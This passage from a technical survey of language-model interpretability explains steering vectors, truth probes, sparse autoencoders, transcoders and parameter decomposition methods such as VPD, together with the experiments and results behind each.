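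Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. In one, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. For each of 250 questions, he recorded the layer-13 activation once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the other answer. He averaged the differences between these pairs to get the steering vector s. He then added s to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much this changed the difference between the model's raw scores for the short-sighted answer and the alternative.

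Steering had a positive effect on average, but it pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond. One was d′, calculated from the activations' positions along s. The other was directional agreement, the average cosine between s and the individual differences Δᵢ that make it up. If the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel when averaged:

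|s| = average of |Δᵢ| cos(Δᵢ, s)

For the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as s, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.5. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below about 0.25.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size is automatic, because differences that agree produce a longer s, and a longer s shifts the activations further at the same λ. Braun's better evidence is that steering also backfired on fewer questions in datasets with high agreement, which a longer vector would not produce by itself.

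The predictors hold up in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |s|² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. The correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. Across all the models, it was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

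The reason is less clear. Braun argues that many behaviours do not correspond to a single direction. He tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and with each, steering backfired on 29% to 43% of the questions. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), a curved path outperformed a straight one on three of four behaviours, which fits this view. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results suggest that the direction may exist but that the examples give a poor estimate of it. They generated artificial activations containing one known direction and many distracting ones, and the ratio closely tracked how well s matched the known direction (rank correlation 0.91). However, they had built a correct direction into this data, so the experiment cannot show whether real behaviours have one.

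Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors' average effects were similar. Successful steering with a vector is therefore weak evidence that it is the only direction for that behaviour.

### Missing labels and misleading ones

A supervised search starts from a concept that someone has labelled, so a truth probe doesn't show whether the model also represents what its user expects to hear. In ordinary truth datasets, true statements are also the expected ones, so a probe might respond to truth or to expectation. Ying and colleagues had to think of this possibility before they could test it. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made false statements the expected ones, and the ordinary truth probes failed.

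When two properties go together in the examples, the direction will mix them. Suppose a researcher wants an honesty direction, and the honest answer is "Yes" in 90% of the training questions and "No" in the rest, with the dishonest answers the other way round. Let v_H be the vector that separates honest from dishonest answers, and v_Y the vector that separates "Yes" from "No". The difference of means is then

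s = v_H + (0.9 − 0.1)v_Y = v_H + 0.8v_Y

If v_Y is three times as long as v_H, most of s concerns the word "Yes", and steering with it will mainly make the model more agreeable. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help, because the error is in the average itself. An equal mix of "Yes" and "No" would remove v_Y, but a researcher would have to notice the problem first. Joshi and colleagues point out that if two properties, such as sentiment and topic, *always* change together, researchers cannot use the data to separate them.

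Leaving the full stop off test sentences can make truth look one-dimensional. Vicidomini compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", reading the activation at the last token. That token is the same in both sentences if they end with a full stop, but otherwise it is "star" or "planet", so the activations also reflect the difference in words. When he left out the full stop, a single direction did almost as well as a full probe in every model he tested. He concluded that the direction encoded the identity of the word.

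A correlation can also reverse in new material. Laubrock's probes learned to recognise AI-written newspaper articles. In the Gemma models, however, features that indicated AI writing in the articles indicated human writing in chat messages, and the probes tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

Researchers can also find directions with slightly less labeling. Vicidomini also used a method that takes pairs of statements differing in truth, without labels for which one is true, and finds the direction along which the pairs differ most. When he mixed affirmative and negated pairs, this direction nearly matched t_P (a cosine of 0.959) and was only weakly aligned with t_G (0.157). No label described this direction, although someone still had to decide that the pairs should differ in truth.

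## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds directions without anyone choosing a concept first. It is a small neural network that researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations, without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and how to rebuild each activation from a few of them. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers work out what the latents mean after training.

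### From an activation to a sparse code

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons.

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent activations f:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

W has one row for each latent. The encoder multiplies h by that row, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Ideally only a few latents stay above zero, which makes f a sparse code. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions in these amounts:

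ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The rest, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty on the total activity of the latents. The directions have length 1 because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

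In the colour example, deleting the negative projections gave the right strengths when one colour was active but halved them when red and green were both active. An SAE's encoder has the same problem if the rows of W are the three colour directions, because its ReLU deletes negative projections. The encoder makes a single pass through one matrix, and no choice of weights gets every mixture right. Bricken and colleagues thought this weakness might be useful, because a stronger algorithm could recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

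The penalty also distorts the code. If a single feature of strength a is active, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore understates the feature by λ/2, and ignores it if its strength is below λ/2. This problem led researchers to try other nonlinearities, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare:

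| Nonlinearity | Rule | Code if the encoder's raw values are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative values to zero | 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | Keep the k largest values | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 2 | Keep values above a threshold learned for each latent | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK needs no sparsity penalty, because k fixes the number of active latents. BatchTopK, a variant, fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of on their total activation.

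Researchers label latents the same way they label neurons, usually by giving a language model the text that activates each one. Training does not use these labels.

### What the loss assumes

An SAE treats an activation as a sum of separate contributions, because its decoder only adds. The directions are fixed, so a latent for French always adds a vector in the same direction, whatever the text is about. The contributions can't be negative, so opposites such as singular and plural need a latent each. If two codes rebuild an activation equally well, the sparsity penalty favours the one with less activity, on the assumption that a sparser code is a truer one. The loss doesn't include the model's later layers, so an SAE can learn features that the model never uses.

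*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the encoder in each kind of SAE also builds in assumptions about the geometry of concepts, and that the SAE can isolate only concepts that fit them. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when its projection exceeds some value, which means everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others.

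One experiment tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate each of the outer clusters from the rest, but not the inner clusters, which lay closer to the origin. Each latent received an F1 score, which combines the share of a concept's points that activate the latent with the share of the latent's active points that belong to the concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if, for example, it is active on every point in the cluster and on twice as many points outside it.

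TopK SAEs have a different limitation, because they use the same number of latents for every input. In a test with concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, they explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions it occupied. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE that measures distances to learned points instead of projections, and it scored 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. This design also relies on an assumption, which is that distance separates concepts.

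These clusters were artificial, but SAEs trained on an image model gave similar results. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents isolated some classes of image much better than others. Two SAEs with equally good reconstructions can therefore reveal different concepts. Concepts that lie along a curve are also difficult for standard SAEs, which need a group of latents to span each one, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026).

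### Splitting, composition and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents specific to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They found one in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text.

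*Towards Monosemanticity* used the term "feature splitting" for what happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones, and suggested that it was fairly harmless. The paper proposed that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which a small dictionary summarises by merging similar ones. If so, the choice of dictionary size only changes how detailed the summary is.

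Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square". If the dictionary has a latent for each, an activation with both at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may therefore learn nine combinations instead of six basic features, even if colour and shape are unrelated. The combinations make the code sparser but not more faithful to the model, which represents colour and shape separately.

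The sparsity penalty also leads to absorption, in which a general latent does not activate where a more specific one does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) give an example from work by Chanin and colleagues, with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Since every "lion" starts with L, the SAE can reduce the penalty by building the L direction into the lion latent and leaving the general latent off. Someone who labels the general latent "starts with L" will be right about the words that activate it, but may wrongly conclude that the model does not represent "lion" as starting with L.

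Bricken and colleagues saw a similar pattern before the term "absorption" existed. One of their latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. In a random sample of Arabic text, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different Arabic latent activated on exactly those five. Absorption may not affect all SAEs equally. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their SAEs, which they trained on MLP outputs, but they warn that researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream. Absorption is a problem for monitoring a model because an inactive latent doesn't prove that its concept is absent.

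The features an SAE finds also depend on its sparsity setting, λ. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered those features almost perfectly, but only within a certain range of λ. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers cannot directly check whether λ is in that range.

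### What a dictionary misses

Leask and colleagues tested whether small SAEs are complete using a method they call stitching. They took two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and added latents from the larger one to the smaller one. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, that latent was novel, meaning it supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated information already there, and it had to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE were usually novel, and 657 of the 1,536 fell below or close to that threshold.

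Features missing from an SAE's dictionary account for some of its reconstruction error, so researchers can't treat that error as random noise. The larger SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller one had no similar latent. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's average squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern was similar for the other unmatched latents.

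Reconstruction error also makes the model worse at predicting text. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructions from 4,096 latents, the reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. With 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty, they preserved 94.5%. The researchers expect that many rare features each account for a little of the rest.

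An SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering almost none of the right features, and rare features are the hardest to recover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with artificial activations in 100 dimensions, generated from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered just 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

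TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% also shows how much the dictionary depends on its training data, since the tests differed mainly in how often each feature appeared. Templeton and colleagues saw a related effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, where rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. The source of the text may matter too. Cho and colleagues argue that text from outside sources can be partly unfamiliar to the model, and they got more consistent features by training SAEs on text the model had generated itself (cited in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*).

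### Would another SAE find the same features?

If SAEs found the model's basic parts, a latent should not break down into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with E, among others.

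A meta-SAE's loss always rewards splitting latents into parts, but there are two reasons to take these parts seriously. Given only the labels of the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on activations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so a latent such as "Einstein" may contain something these parts don't capture.

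Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs find the same features when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and paired up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

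Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Unmatched latents had worse labels on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Any single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features.

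Earlier studies had found less dependence on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported training runs that were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such studies used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, and they also found that ReLU SAEs overlap more across seeds than TopK ones. In their TopK SAEs, overlap fell as the dictionary or k grew, but rose with longer training.

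Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their figure is probably higher partly because they used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. The average combines many latents that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none.

Unstable latents respond to surface details, such as punctuation and fragments of words, more often than stable ones do. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from each group, taking out four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

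However, unstable latents are not simply noise, because those from different runs seem to be different directions within roughly the same subspace. This agreement is fairly weak, since the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's. More usefully, Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the most reproducible latents of several runs. After a little more training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

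### Random networks and random dictionaries

Interpretable latents might reflect the text more than the model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model richer structure.

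Heap and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on both versions. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated the latent. In many cases, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

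One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences. Suppose the vectors entering a network have the form x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

Rx = (RD)z

The sparse list z is unchanged even though the directions are different, so an SAE can still find "the word *file*" in the result. The label will be correct, but it describes the input rather than anything the network has learned.

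Other evidence shows that trained networks do contain more than random ones. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, label scores clearly separated the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, although it narrowed in larger ones. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained chess-playing transformer than in a random one. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. Their experiment shows that a high average label score is poor evidence of learned features, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in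 trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions: one with fixed random decoder directions, one with fixed random encoder weights, and a "soft-frozen" one whose decoder directions had to stay within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 of their random starting directions. If the standard tests measured whether an SAE had learned the right features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much better than the restricted ones.

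Ordinary SAEs often did no better than the soft-frozen version. Labels for the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The soft-frozen version did as well or better on a test that changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Even the version with fixed random directions matched an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts such as sentiment from a single latent, with an accuracy of 0.70 in one comparison. Some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

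However, the soft-frozen directions aren't entirely random, because training can still change them substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a useful direction learned during training. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The versions with truly fixed parts did noticeably worse on other tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with a little over 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. If a new design clearly beat all three versions, that would be better evidence that it had found real features.

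### What SAEs are good for

SAEs can find features that nobody would have thought to build a probe for, such as base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and found latents for particular landmarks, errors in code, sycophantic praise and deception. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

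Interventions provide the best evidence that some latents are more than patterns in the text. An SAE's training uses no information about what later layers do with an activation, so there is no reason to expect a latent that merely summarised the text to affect the output in a way that fits its label. Yet when Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and when they held latents at high values, the model produced text that matched the labels. Templeton and colleagues held a latent for transport infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its normal maximum. Asked for the best way to get to a shop down the street, the model recommended walking before the intervention and walking across the bridge during it.

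Steering a model with SAE features is not yet reliable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main experiments with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

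Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, doubt that an SAE provides the one correct list of a model's features, but think it can still provide a useful description. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. This pragmatic view seems right for exploration, where researchers only need a latent to suggest a hypothesis they can test by other means. It offers less support for using SAEs to show that a model lacks some feature, because an SAE with a different size or seed might have found it.

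### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to imitate an MLP layer. Its encoder reads the layer's input h, and its decoder tries to produce the layer's output:

loss = |MLP(h) − (c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each transcoder latent reads from one direction before the MLP layer and writes to another after it. This makes connections between layers easier to trace than with SAEs, which require a researcher to follow the signal through the MLP's own neurons. If an earlier latent writes along d and a later one reads along w, the dot product w·d gives the strength of the direct connection between them through the residual stream, apart from rescaling. Researchers have used transcoders to simplify circuits in GPT-2, and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders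 for Interpretability* (2025) argues for preferring them to SAEs.

A cross-layer transcoder extends the transcoder to the whole model. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, a single latent can represent their combined effect, which makes the circuit shorter.

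Transcoders, like SAEs, are trained to favor sparse codes, so the arithmetic behind "blue square" and "lion" applies to them too. Korznikov and colleagues have not yet run their random controls on transcoders. Transcoders carry a further risk because they replace part of the computation. A transcoder learns to match the MLP's outputs on its training data, but it may compute them by different steps than the MLP does.

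## Components of the model's parameters

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parameter components that add up to the original weights. Any selection of these components is also a set of weights that the same architecture could run. Unlike a transcoder, the method does not replace any of the model's computation.

The case for splitting weights is that activations are only the results of the model's computation. An SAE might find "plural subject" at one layer and "plural verb" at a later one, but it does not show how the weights in between turn the first into the second. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, add that training builds a network's mechanisms by changing its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue may involve many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a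 single vector in parameter space, with one number for every weight, implements it. Removing this vector from the weights should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

The smallest possible component is a single weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in a weight-sparse transformer each have one short description that identifies their use. Ordinary models have far more nonzero weights, and a mechanism in them probably involves many weights at once.

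### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues want components that add up to the model's weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The first requirement is easy to meet by itself. A list of every neuron's weights meets it, but the list is long, and many of the neurons are polysemantic.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the model's output. It then trains the sum of the k highest-ranked components to reproduce that output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three small artificial networks, but it was impractical for larger ones. Each component had as many parameters as the whole model, the results depended heavily on the choice of k, and gradients often give poor estimates of a component's effect.

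*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input. It checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. SPD worked on artificial networks, but random removal proved too lenient a test for language models.

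Adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use) adds a search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used it to decompose a small language model.

### Splitting a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. It takes a vector h and outputs u multiplied by the dot product v·h. For example, if v is (1, −1), u is (2, 0, 1) and h is (3, 1), the dot product is 2 and the output is (4, 0, 2). A subcomponent therefore responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. Storing a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes about 2.4 million numbers, but storing a rank-one matrix of the same size takes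 only 3,840.

Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, produce no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD allows more, because a model that stores features in superposition may also have more mechanisms than dimensions. The remainder, Δ, is whatever must be added to the subcomponents for the sum to equal the original matrix. VPD always treats Δ as unneeded and uses a penalty to keep it small, so that it can't contain important computations.

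The second network, called the causal importance function, is a transformer that reads the model's activations at every layer. For each subcomponent at each token, it outputs a number g between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the model needs that subcomponent there. Going by its published dimensions, the network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

To test the estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

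m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask can take any value from g to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If the estimates are right, the model's output should stay roughly the same for every combination of masks.

### Two pieces that cancel

It would be simpler to remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check the output, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a model's score for some word is 5, and that subcomponents A and B contribute +3 and −3 to it. With masks a and b, the score becomes

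5 + 3a − 3b

The score is 5 with pieces A and B both in place, and also 5 with both removed. Removing only A lowers it to 2, and removing only B raises it to 8. Someone who tried only removing both would conclude that the model needs neither piece.

VPD counts both as important. If both have an importance of 0, their masks can take any values from 0 to 1, and the score can be wrong by as much as 3. Raising only A's importance to 1 doesn't help, because A then always contributes 3 while B may be missing. In general, the largest possible error is 3(1 − g), where g is the smaller of the two importances, so training can reduce this error only by raising both.

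An explanation that omits A and B is shorter and predicts the same score, but omitting them can cause errors when researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If a second input needs A but not B, the combined explanation would keep A and drop B, which gives the wrong score of 8 on the first input. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a decomposition contains a separate, invented component for every training input. Each component reproduces the right output when the others are absent, so the decomposition passes the joint test perfectly, but researchers learn nothing about the model from it.

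### Random masks and worst-case masks

No one can test every combination of masks, so SPD draws each r at random. Under random masks, A and B cause an average error of 1. With 100 such pairs, most of the random errors would cancel, leaving a typical error of about 12, but the worst combination of masks would produce an error of 300. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained with random masks alone, adversarially chosen masks could make the decomposed model do worse than random guessing.

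VPD therefore also uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the output differ as much as possible from the original. The subcomponents and the importance function are trained against these masks as well as random ones. The full loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen by the adversary |
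| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of all subcomponents, so that each input needs few |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder penalty | The size of Δ |

An adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict. In a model with superposition, many inactive circuits each contribute a little interference, which normally cancels out. The adversary could remove the negative contributions and let the positive ones add up. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same r for a subcomponent throughout a batch of text, so that it has to find general flaws and can't exploit the noise in one sentence. They say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

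### What counts as one mechanism

VPD assumes that a model's mechanisms add up in parameter space, that each input needs only a few of them, and that a simple mechanism has low rank.

The subcomponents' weights add up exactly to the model's weights, but their effects may not be additive. If one subcomponent gives a ReLU neuron an input of 1 and another gives it −2, the neuron outputs 1 for the first alone, 0 for the second alone and 0 for both together. Researchers therefore still have to find out how the subcomponents interact. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the strength of these interactions with gradients, but point out that the resulting diagrams don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

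Low rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity because one rank-one piece can contain several mechanisms. If mechanisms A and B read from different directions but write to the same one, their sum is still a rank-one matrix:

uv_Aᵀ + uv_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ

Suppose the model uses A on four tokens and B on four others. If A and B are combined into one piece, that piece is important on eight tokens. If they are separate, each is important on four. The total importance is eight either way, so the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them.

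The frequency penalty lowers the loss when the combined piece is split. It multiplies each piece's total importance s by log₂(1 + s). The combined piece has s = 8, so its penalty is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. The two separate pieces have s = 4 each, so their total penalty is 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical example with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits run one at a time, and each group of eight shares the same input or output neurons. Without the frequency penalty, nothing in VPD's loss would favor using more than eight pieces.

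They also saw signs of the problem in real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when v·h was positive and another when it was negative, much like the Llama neurons that respond to different things depending on the sign. The penalty doesn't always solve this. One subcomponent in their main decomposition responds to female names and words about women, but also to various other contexts, some apparently scientific.

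The opposite problem arises when a mechanism needs several subcomponents, perhaps in different matrices, which researchers then have to group. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, so they can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens. Mayner tested other ways of grouping in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. He predicted that comparing the subcomponents' effects on the output would work best, but grouping them by joint activity better recovered the known mechanisms of a small network.

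### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, about 10,000 were "alive" at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 of them to process each token.

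The original model has a loss of 2.71, where lower means better predictions. The loss of the decomposed version depends on the masks:

| Masks (without the remainder Δ) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0, fully on | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
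| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5, fully on | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss. All the subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, but the 205 that supposedly matter at a token predict text only as well as the model did about 12% of the way through training. A roughly comparable figure for GPT-4 is 10%, measured when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer.

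Random masks also give a lower loss than keeping only the important subcomponents. On average, a random mask leaves a subcomponent with zero importance at half strength, so the subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded still seem to contribute something.

Worst-case masks do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore ruins the model, and the researchers say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

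### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active units, the loss rose less with VPD than with transcoders. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or the parameters those units contained.

But VPD trains on the model's final output, which this test measures, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. One set with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

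These transcoders were less reliable when their inputs differed from those they were trained on. A transcoder in a later layer can read either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could build up. Those trained with the errors present did badly on the original activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. This consistency is its advantage, and it matters if the aim is to understand the original layers and not just to imitate them.

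Subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, provided that importance values below 0.1 counted as inactive. They were easier to interpret than the latents of transcoders trained on the final output. In the test, a language model saw several text examples that activated a unit and one that did not, and had to pick out the odd one.

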